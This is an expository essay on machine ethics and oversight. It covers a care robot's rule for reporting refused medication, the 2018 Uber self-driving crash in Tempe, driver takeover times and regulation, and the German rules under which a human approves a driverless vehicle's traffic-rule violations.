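The most exact version of the rule, from 2013, is in Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH*. GenEth is a program that builds a rule in dialogue with an ethicist, starting with no duties. The ethicist describes a case and says which action is right. If two cases have identical scores but opposite answers, the program reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or widen a scale.

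The dialogue about medication began with three cases in which the patient refuses. The table shows the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying.

| If the patient misses the dose | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient comes to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| The patient loses a small benefit, such as some comfort | 0 | +2 | −2 | Don't notify |
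| The patient loses a considerable benefit, such as relief from debilitating symptoms | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

The considerable benefit at first had the same scores as the small one, but the right answers differed, so the ethicist widened the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2, which doubled the difference in scores. In a fourth case, only a small benefit was at stake, but the patient didn't respond at all. The right answer was to notify, so the ethicist added a duty to maximize interaction.

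In the final rule, notifying is preferable if it does better than not notifying by at least 1 on harm, at least 1 on interaction or at least 3 on benefit. A last clause makes an action preferable if it is no more than 1 worse on harm, autonomy and interaction, and no more than 3 worse on benefit. This clause stops the robot from notifying when the benefit is small, because not notifying is then 2 worse on benefit, which is within the limit of 3, while notifying is 2 worse on autonomy, which is over the limit of 1.

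The clause on harm doesn't include autonomy, so once the harm score crosses the threshold, the robot sends the notification whatever reason the patient gives. The Andersons thought this dilemma needed an autonomy scale of only −1 to +1, so a refusal out of deep conviction counts the same as one out of irritation.

### One dose through the day

To see the rule at work, take a tablet that is due at 10:00. All the hours and rates in this example are invented, as is the threshold for a second reminder, and only the notification thresholds come from the 2013 rule. The doctor has entered "some" harm, which would be complete after eight hours, and a small benefit. Suppose that the harm builds up evenly, so that after $t$ hours notifying has a harm score of $t/8$ and not notifying has $-t/8$. The difference is

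$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{t}{8} - \left(-\frac{t}{8}\right) = \frac{t}{4}.$$

Suppose also that the robot gives a second reminder when this difference reaches 0.5, since a reminder intrudes less than a report.

| Time | Difference on harm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | The robot reminds the patient, who says "later", and it goes on with other work |
| 12:00 | 0.5 | It reminds him again, and he refuses |
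| 14:00 | 1 | It e-mails the doctor |
| 18:00 | 2 | The harm is complete if nobody has acted |

If the tablet only made the patient more comfortable, the difference in benefit would never exceed 2, and the robot would never report him. If its benefit were considerable and declined steadily over the same eight hours, the difference would reach 3 at 16:00.

The doctor in this example has four hours to act partly because the program happened to learn a threshold of 1 for harm. The ethicist's cases establish whether harm justifies a report, but not how early to send it. The difference on harm in those cases was either 2 or 0, so a threshold of 2 would have fitted them just as well. With that threshold, the e-mail would go out at 18:00, too late to prevent anything.

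The rule also ignores how long the overseer takes to respond. If the doctor reads the robot's 14:00 e-mail three hours late, only one hour is left to act. If missing a drug would cause harm within two hours, the robot would need to phone the doctor or alert a nurse in the building. The rule has no further step if nobody replies. Unlike the cost rule for software assistants, it also doesn't account for the demands on the doctor's attention, so a ward full of forgetful patients could fill the doctor's inbox.

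Anderson and Anderson imagine a better sequence in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*. A robot reminds a resident to take his medicine while he is deep in conversation, and accepts when he says he will take it later. It returns when he may soon be in pain. When he ignores it, it explains why it can't accept another delay, and when he still doesn't respond, it tells a nurse in person. A nurse can walk over and ask him why, which a doctor at a screen can't do.

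### Testing against ethicists

Most of the testing has compared the rule's answers with those of ethicists. The original rule gave the right answer in 14 cases that were new to the program, but these were versions of the same dilemma, with the same three duties and the same two actions. The 2013 exercise showed that GenEth could derive an equivalent rule without starting from a fixed list of duties. This is a useful check on the software, but the Andersons already had the rule they were looking for.

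They also proposed an "Ethical Turing Test", in which an ethicist and a machine respond to the same dilemmas and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's. When they ran one, the ethicists agreed with the machine on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%). The test drew on principles from GenEth, which has worked on several domains, so this score doesn't measure the medication rule alone.

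Even perfect agreement would leave practical questions open. An ethicist who reads that a missed dose will cause harm can say that the robot should notify someone, but on a real ward the doctor may have entered the wrong number of hours, the patient may already have taken the tablet from the bedside table, or the robot may have misheard him. The Andersons demonstrated the rule on Nao as a prototype, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran a later eldercare system on both a simulated and a real robot. These demonstrations show that a robot can carry out the rule, but a trial with patients would be needed to show whether they end up healthier or feel less respected.

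### What the scores leave out

The numbers are less objective than they look. When entering a medicine, the doctor has to decide whether a sleepless night counts as "some" harm or only a lost benefit, perhaps without realising that this is a moral decision. Under the 2013 rule, that choice determines whether the robot ever reports the patient.

The five inputs also omit the harm the medicine does. A patient may refuse a tablet because yesterday's dose made her sick, or because it leaves her too drowsy to enjoy a visit from her grandchildren. Unless the doctor has already subtracted these side effects from the expected good, the robot treats the medicine as if it had none.

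The Andersons could reply that their method exposes such judgements. The robot can trace a notification to a clause of the rule, and the clause to the cases behind it, so a critic can see which judgement to dispute. If two cases with the same scores deserve different answers, the ethicist can add a duty, as happened with the silent patient. This is an advantage over a rule hidden in a programmer's code. But the ethicist can make that correction only if somebody notices the missing consideration, and the patient, who is best placed to notice it, takes no part in the dialogue.

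### When ethicists disagree

The method depends on cases with an agreed answer, and one objection is that ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that contested issues such as abortion get so much attention that people overlook how much is settled, such as the wrongness of slavery. They also think that scoring a disputed case may resolve the dispute, or at least show exactly what it is about. Where no consensus exists, they would not let machines act, even if people then go without machines they would like to use. Anderson and colleagues expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other.

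*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* offers some support for this optimism from a rival theory. It proposes that a care machine may eventually have a single duty, which is to *satisfice* expected welfare, meaning to aim for a good enough level of it instead of the highest. Defenders of this approach say it gives the same answer as the Andersons' duties in the medication case. If so, a hospital could adopt the robot's behaviour without first settling which theory is right, and success in this case would be no evidence for the theory of prima facie duties.

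Restricting the robot to cases on which ethicists agree is sensible, but it can be hard to apply. Somebody has to recognise that a case is controversial, and a robot that knows only a handful of scores may lack the fact that makes it so. For example, Nao's inputs don't include the religious patient's reason for refusing. Keeping the robot from deciding isn't neutral either, because its designers still have to choose a default action for the disputed cases.

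### Reporting a competent patient

Notifying a doctor is an intrusion, so the Andersons always score it as counting against autonomy. In later slides, Anderson and Anderson (2017) list warning the patient as a separate action from notifying. A warning gives the patient a chance to explain, take the tablet or object before anyone else is told.

A single score for notifying can't reflect who receives the message, though. Many patients would mind a report to their own doctor less than one to a daughter who is already pressing them to move into a home. In *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) used interviews and discussions from a European project on care robots to examine the tensions such a robot can create between older people, their professional carers, and their friends and relatives, for example when it acts as a monitor. A rule that sends an alert to "a human"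 without specifying which one favours some of these people over others.

Assuming that the patient is competent causes problems whether or not he is. If he is, it is hard to see why the robot should report a decision that is his to make, at least when he has understood the risk. If he isn't, the robot may give too much weight to his refusal and say nothing about a benefit that he would want if he understood it. Under the standard in the Andersons' 2007 article, a fully autonomous decision must be intentional, informed, and sufficiently free of pressure from others, lack of money, pain, the effects of medication and irrational fear. Nao detects only the refusal, while even a doctor may need a long conversation to establish whether the decision meets that standard.

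Many likely users fall between these two conditions. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal for their age. People with this condition can often decide about their own medicines, but they may forget that they have already refused or taken a dose. In a pilot study, Respess and colleagues had 11 older adults and 9 family care partners interact with Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support. It makes sense to include family partners, since the robot may alert them, but twenty participants are too few to show what most families want.

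### What people want from the robot

Most older adults prefer to be involved in decisions about their health, as Wilson (2020) notes in work on robots that help with medication. In the Andersons' design, the overseer supplies all the medical inputs and the patient can only comply, refuse or say nothing. A robot could instead ask the patient in advance, at a calm moment, which missed doses it may report and to whom. He would then have agreed to the later report, although he might change his mind. People who set such rules for a software assistant mostly chose "ask me", and a patient who did the same would put off the decision until he refuses a dose.

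Studies of forced medication suggest that the public judges robots more strictly than human nurses. Laakasuo and colleagues ran a field study with 30 people and four experiments with 2,150 in total, using stories in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants were more accepting of forced medication by a human nurse than by an advanced robot, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's autonomy. EthEl and Nao never force anyone to take anything, so the results don't show how people feel about a robot e-mailing the doctor. But they suggest that a designer can't justify a robot's action just by pointing out that a human nurse would do the same.

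*Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for the home that can keep track of a user's medicines on its own and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well. An alert about feeling unwell intrudes less than a report of a refusal, because a person who feels ill will often want someone to know. But it could come too late for someone who skips a blood-pressure tablet, since high blood pressure may cause no symptoms until it has done serious damage.

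## Crashes that leave no time to ask anyone

A care robot can take hours to decide whether to e-mail a doctor, but a car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers 20 metres every second and may have only a second or two to respond to an emergency. Nobody can answer a question in that time, so somebody must choose the car's response beforehand.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An experimental ADS that Uber had installed was driving the car, a Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as a human on the loop, employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision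 Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
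| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay where she was |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
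| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the ADS had trouble predicting where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on how that type of object usually behaves, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed. As Herzberg crossed the road, the software therefore kept treating her as something that had just appeared. It could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

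Uber knew that people crossed the road like this, and in effect left its human operators to deal with the hazard. It trained them for the situation with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

When an ADS reclassifies an object near its path several times, there is good reason to doubt its classifications. A rule that alerted the operator to such changes might have given Vasquez three or four seconds' warning, but it might also have produced so many false alarms that she learned to ignore them.

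### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the automated driving system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. During that second, the system checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the second began.

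Uber said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. This was a reasonable worry, since in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had run into the back of the car. But the remedy depended on an operator who was already watching and had understood the danger.

After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

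The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 metres per second cubed, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

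The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results are optimistic, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

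Uber later stopped suppressing braking, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and kept the Volvo's own system switched on. It also made the ADS keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was by then testing at no more than 25 mph. According to Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

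### The operator who took the blame

Vasquez spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, including five of the last six seconds. Records show her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Newsday (2023) reports that her lawyers denied she had been watching it and said she was looking at a messaging program on a work phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

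The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment to stop in time. Even an attentive operator might have braked too late, since some drivers in Victor's experiments saw the obstacle and still waited for the car to respond.

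The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it should have known that Vasquez's behaviour was not an isolated case. She had already driven the same loop 73 times with the ADS in control, and the agency notes that the less often a system fails, the less carefully people watch it.

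In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. Jones Day (2019), a law firm, notes that the prosecutor's office did not explain why. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith warned in KPBS's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) that the prosecutor's letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors did charge Vasquez with negligent homicide, and one of them told the judge that she "had one job and one job only". In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

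In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can end up bearing responsibility for the failure of a system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish drew the idea from accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

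Tempe is an imperfect example because Vasquez could have watched the road, as her employer had told her to, and so was partly to blame. But the job required her to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happened, which people do badly, and Uber had removed the colleague beside her and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. Vasquez can be responsible for her inattention while Uber is responsible for a design that let it lead to a death. Prosecutors held only Vasquez responsible.

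### How long a driver needs

If the ADS had sounded its alarm as soon as it recognised the emergency, Vasquez would have had 1.2 seconds instead of 0.2. Research on *takeover time* suggests that this would still have been too little. Takeover time is usually the interval between a vehicle's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, and the averages from individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent or they had practised, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or doing another task that needed their eyes. A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found that such tasks harm both the speed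 and the quality of a takeover. Quality matters because a driver can take the wheel quickly without having understood the traffic.

Average takeover times also don't show how slow some drivers are, and a rule has to be safe for those drivers too. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without any urgency, their takeover times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

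UN Regulation 157 sets international requirements for cars that drive themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat may stop watching. The first version, in force since 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning called a *transition demand*, which must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car must wait until at least ten seconds after the demand before beginning a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, unless a serious fault forces it to begin at once. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Newer versions of the regulation also allow it to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

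Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time, but shorter than the slowest times that Eriksson and Stanton recorded. It also falls within the range that road engineers allow. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, cites American guidance that drivers need 200 to 400 metres to notice and respond to an unusual situation at 100 km/h, which is 7 to 14 seconds of travel. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so it has to detect the reason for the demand from about that far away. This is realistic for a motorway exit or planned roadworks, but not for someone who steps out from behind a van.

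For sudden dangers, the regulation therefore does not rely on the driver. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer by itself, braking at full force if necessary. Uber's car in Tempe relied on the human to act when there was least time to do so. Under the regulation, the car requests a response from the driver only when there is time for one, and stops by default if none comes. However, stopping in a motorway lane is also hazardous.

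The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. The car must monitor signs such as eye movements or use of the controls, and warn the driver when it detects too few of them. If the driver doesn't respond to the warning, the car issues a transition demand. Uber had the camera for such a check in 2018 but installed real-time monitoring only after the crash.

### Legal protection in the driver's seat

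The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to prevent moral crumple zones. While an authorised self-driving car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the *user-in-charge*, cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company behind the authorisation has to answer for the driving instead, and regulators can penalise it.

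A user-in-charge must remain fit to drive and respond to a transition demand, and keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. The protection ends when the period allowed for taking over runs out, and the user is then responsible for the driving again. Under the Act, the length of that period therefore affects criminal liability as well as safety. If it is too short, the user could be blamed for a crash that happens a few seconds after the alarm, before they have had a real chance to take control.

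The protection would probably not have helped Vasquez, because it covers authorised vehicles whose users may stop monitoring the road, and she was paid to monitor an experimental system during a test. The Act also did not take full effect when it passed. In June 2025 the UK government said it aimed to finish implementing it in the second half of 2027.

### Choosing how to crash

A better braking system would have saved Herzberg, but Goodall argues that even a perfect automated car will sometimes crash. A car waiting at a red light, with traffic on every side, cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind it. When a collision is unavoidable, a human driver reacts in the moment, but an automated car follows logic that a programmer may have written years earlier.

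Goodall gives the example of a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past. A simple way to choose is to calculate the expected harm of each option:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of an option, $P(x \mid X)$ is the probability of $x$ if the car takes that option, and $s(x)$ is its severity. The car should take the option with the lowest total. The main technical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, and the moral difficulty lies in deciding how severe each outcome is.

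The table applies this to the bridge, using invented severities. Squeezing past has a 10% chance of harming nobody and a 90% chance of causing a crash, with a severity of 80 for the car's occupant and 70 for the people in the bus.

| Option | Expected harm in the car | Expected harm in the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off the bridge | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Hit the bus head-on | 40 | 50 | 90 |
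| Squeeze past | 72 | 63 | 135 |

A car that counts only its own occupant hits the bus, while one that counts everyone equally drives off the bridge. The two cars use the same sensors and arithmetic, so the difference comes entirely from the decision about whose injuries to include in $s$.

One reply to Goodall is that such dilemmas are rare and that a car can seldom predict the outcomes well enough to choose between them. The Tempe crash supports this reply, because nobody there had to choose between victims. But it also supports Goodall's main point, because Uber's engineers had made moral decisions in advance through what looked like brake controller settings. They had decided how much unnecessary braking they would accept to avoid hitting someone, and that it wasn't worth reducing the severity of a crash they couldn't prevent.

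The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) that manufacturers can't avoid such decisions by handing control back to the driver. A driver who has been reading or dozing can't work out what is happening on the road in the last moments before a crash, and not having to watch the road is much of the reason for having such a car. Lin also points out that we can forgive a driver's panicked swerve as a reflex, while the same swerve by a programmed car looks premeditated. A manufacturer could reply that handing over works well when the warning is long enough, as on the approach to a motorway exit, but this doesn't make a handover workable one second before impact. Premeditation also has advantages, since other people can examine and correct a written rule before anyone is hurt.

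### Manufacturer, user or state

If someone has to decide in advance, the manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it knows the car and can test the consequences of each setting. But it also has reasons to favour its customers over strangers, and a smooth ride over one with frequent hard braking.

The philosopher and engineer Jason Millar argues that a car's user should decide how it responds in a crash that could kill them. In his example, a car is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in its path. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. Millar says that an engineer who settles this in advance is making a deeply personal decision on someone else's behalf. A doctor who did that without the patient's consent would be acting paternalistically, even with good intentions. Millar thinks someone who would rather die than kill a child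 should be able to own a car that would swerve.

The comparison is weak because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks his own life, while a car's owner would also be choosing for people who never agreed to the setting, such as the child. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save a greater number of others, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their occupants. If every buyer could choose, pedestrians might face a fleet of cars set to put their occupants first. Millar's argument is stronger for settings that put only the user at risk, since an owner could reasonably accept some danger to himself but not impose it on a cyclist.

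The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, in its 2017 report, wanted society to set the limits on how automated cars behave. Its rules put human life above animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, they forbid distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, or setting victims off against one another. General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who had no part in creating the risk must not be sacrificed. The commission held that a true dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the actual situation for anyone to settle it in advance beyond ethical question.

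This protects people from being ranked by a car, and gives everyone on the road the same rule whoever built or owns the car. The objection is that if a programmer can't standardise the choice between two lives, the car will still follow some default, perhaps braking in a straight line, and somebody has to choose that default. The commission's defenders could answer that such a default at least doesn't select a victim for who she is. The rules also allow cars to reduce the number of injuries but forbid them to trade one victim against another, which can conflict. The Goodall-style calculation that sends the car off the bridge may count as a permitted reduction in injuries or as a forbidden trade.

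Public rules would do the most good if they covered the ordinary settings that mattered in Tempe. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state did not require developers to apply for permission, so no official had to review the setting that suppressed braking for one second. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to submit plans for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review them before the state grants a permit. A reviewer could ask why the car would not brake before an unavoidable crash without having to decide whose life matters more. German law also allows for a person outside the car to approve some manoeuvres, but there was no time for such approval before the car hit Herzberg.

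### When the car may take over from the driver

In the reverse case, a human is driving badly and the car could intervene. In *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to take over control*, Narayanan (2019) proposes a decision rule for this case based on *fuzzy logic*, which allows a statement to be partly true. For example, a speed of up to 40 mph is fully "low risk", a speed of 80 mph or more is fully "high risk", and 60 mph is half of each.

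The system has three inputs: the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's position in its lane and the car's speed. One part rates taking control as right or wrong according to duty. A second rates it as good or bad according to its consequences, including those for the driver's autonomy. Under both, the car should take control if all three inputs are high risk and leave the driver alone if all three are low risk. A third part combines the two ratings. Narayanan prefers this approach to the learning method that the Andersons used for medication because it can handle partial or continuously changing readings.

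Narayanan ran the system through a simulation in which the three inputs rose and fell at different rates. The system found no ethical reason to take control in 227 of 308 samples, favoured taking control in 61, and fell in between in 20. A learning program then extracted rules from these results. One rule was that the car should take over when its speed is above about 66 mph and both the distance and the lane position are risky. The program classified all 308 samples correctly, but the fuzzy system had produced those samples, so this shows only that the program could reproduce the system's behaviour. No drivers took part, and Narayanan chose the settings for demonstration.

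Under these settings, the rule for taking control has no effect unless every input carries some degree of high risk, because fuzzy logic treats a combined condition as only as true as its least true part. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a driver who is perfectly centred in the lane but about to hit a stopped car at 80 mph, or to one about to hit a child at 30 mph. Real emergency braking needs a rule that a single danger can trigger.

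The driver's autonomy also matters less than the description suggests. The inputs don't show whether the driver is awake, drunk or deliberately swerving around a hole, and the part that judges good and bad uses the same three readings as the part that judges right and wrong. Narayanan suggests the car can hand back control when the readings return to low risk, but unless it checks the driver, it could hand control to someone who has fainted.

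Narayanan adapts the method to a dilemma in which the car can hit a pedestrian ahead or swerve and probably kill an adult on the pavement. The inputs include the age of the pedestrian ahead, and avoiding a young pedestrian counts as good. Under the rules extracted from 26 simulated samples, the car brakes and swerves for some pedestrians under 20, and brakes and continues straight for some over 30. Narayanan describes the starting principles as uncontroversial, but the German commission had prohibited this use of age two years earlier.

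The Volvo's disabled safety system had a simpler rule for taking control, which was to warn the driver of an impending collision and brake if the driver didn't respond. It didn't have to estimate anyone's age or the value of autonomy, because a driver about to hit a pedestrian almost never wants to. Interfering is harder to justify when the driver may have a reason for the dangerous manoeuvre, for example when crossing a solid line to get around a fallen cyclist.

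## German law: who may approve the breaking of a traffic rule

A driver may have a good reason to cross a solid line, such as getting around a fallen cyclist. Drivers also cross solid lines to pass a delivery van parked in the lane, and may hardly notice that they have broken a rule. In Germany, a driverless vehicle behind the same van has to stop and ask a human before crossing the line. Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) impose this requirement. Since 2021, they have allowed driverless vehicles in regular operation, but only inside operating areas that the authorities have approved.

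### Stop, propose and wait

According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring, obey traffic rules and avoid accidents. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics, a prohibition the German ethics commission recommended in 2017. The ordinance containing the technical details, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds that the vehicle must not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it.

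If the vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it first brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the *Technical Supervision* (*Technische Aufsicht*) and sends data for judging the situation. The Technical Supervision is a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle but, as with remote assistance at American robotaxi companies, does not steer it remotely. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the bill as it came out of committee, obliges this person to assess the manoeuvre and clear the vehicle to perform it.

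Suppose a driverless shuttle with four passengers is on a narrow two-way street with a solid centre line, and an empty delivery van blocks its lane. The solid line makes passing the van an offence. If the line were dashed, the shuttle could pass without asking anyone, because the ordinance lets it leave its lane to get around an obstacle. The times in the table are invented.

| Time (min:sec) | The shuttle | The Technical Supervision |
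|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Stops behind the van and finds no lawful way past | |
| 0:20 | Switches on its hazard lights, sends images and proposes to cross the line at walking pace | Receives the request |
| 1:30 | Waits | Checks why the shuttle stopped and records the result |
| 2:15 | Waits | Approves the manoeuvre |
| 2:16 | Detects a cyclist in the other lane and stays where it is | |
| 2:30 | Proposes the manoeuvre again | Approves it again |
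| 2:40 | Passes the van and returns to its lane | |

The ordinance sets no deadline for the human's answer. By default the shuttle remains stationary, including when the radio link breaks. The ordinance also does not specify how long the shuttle may wait behind the van before it treats the journey as blocked. The courier may come back after a minute, in which case waiting would have been better than asking.

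The check at 1:30 is compulsory. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the Technical Supervision must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. The exception is when the stopped vehicle endangers the safety or smooth flow of traffic. Someone must then remove it from the road at once and the investigation is done later, using the recorded data. On a narrow street, almost any stopped shuttle obstructs traffic, so the exception could apply to most cases like this one. Its wording also suggests transporting the vehicle away, which would probably take longer than approving the manoeuvre.

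The procedure alerts only the Technical Supervision. It doesn't require anyone to tell the police or the city's parking enforcement, who could have the van moved before it delays the next shuttle.

### When the vehicle must refuse

Under the Act, the vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the Technical Supervision specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and go into a minimal risk condition. The ordinance also prohibits such manoeuvres when the vehicle itself proposed them and a human approved them. It leaves the final decision to the driving system, based on the traffic it detects on the spot. This is why the shuttle stayed behind the van at 2:16. The human had approved the manoeuvre from images that were already out of date.

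The vehicle may refuse a manoeuvre because of danger, but not because the manoeuvre breaks a rule, since the human has just decided that question. The shuttle therefore crosses the line only if the human approves and the vehicle detects no danger. This division of labour is sensible because the vehicle has the better and more recent view of whether the other lane is clear, which is a question of fact. Whether the shuttle may break a rule to save its passengers a wait is a question of value, and the law gives that decision to someone with the authority to make it.

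However, these two checks are not independent, because the human judges from data that the vehicle has selected. If the sensors miss a cyclist, the vehicle will propose the crossing and won't veto it, so the cyclist is protected only if the human notices something in the images.

The vehicle can also refuse wrongly, for example if it mistakes a drifting plastic bag for an animal. The Technical Supervision can't override a refusal remotely, so someone may have to drive the vehicle manually. The ordinance allows a person on foot to do this by remote control from up to 6 metres away, at no more than walking pace. In 2025, Germany adopted a separate ordinance on remote driving that allows a person elsewhere to take control.

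A refusal may also mean that approval has to be requested again. A vehicle without conventional controls can leave a minimal risk condition only if the Technical Supervision initiates it. On a strict reading, the shuttle therefore needs a new approval each time it refuses because of a cyclist, and on a busy street it might never get past the van.

### Who may approve

The Technical Supervision must be a person with a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also have completed the manufacturer's training and hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle. The authorities check criminal and driving records, and anyone with more than three penalty points is unsuitable.

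With the consent of the vehicle's *keeper*, usually the company that runs it, this engineer may delegate work to assistants. Each assistant needs at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, and must complete training by the manufacturer at least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated breakdowns. Assistants who approve manoeuvres must also hold a driving licence. An assistant without an engineering degree may therefore let the shuttle cross the line.

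German law also requires a human to be reachable, whereas systems that need human approval usually depend on the operator to provide someone. To get an operating area approved, the keeper must prove that someone can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle there at any time. If the authority learns that this is no longer true, it must revoke the approval.

If the shuttle hits someone while crossing the line, the keeper is liable regardless of fault, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. German law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption doesn't apply to the Technical Supervision, who is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. Because the victim can get compensation without blaming the Technical Supervision, that person has some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone. But the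 vehicle records the number and times of approvals, so it will be easy to prove that a human approved the manoeuvre, and harder to prove what that person could see.

### How many vehicles one person can oversee

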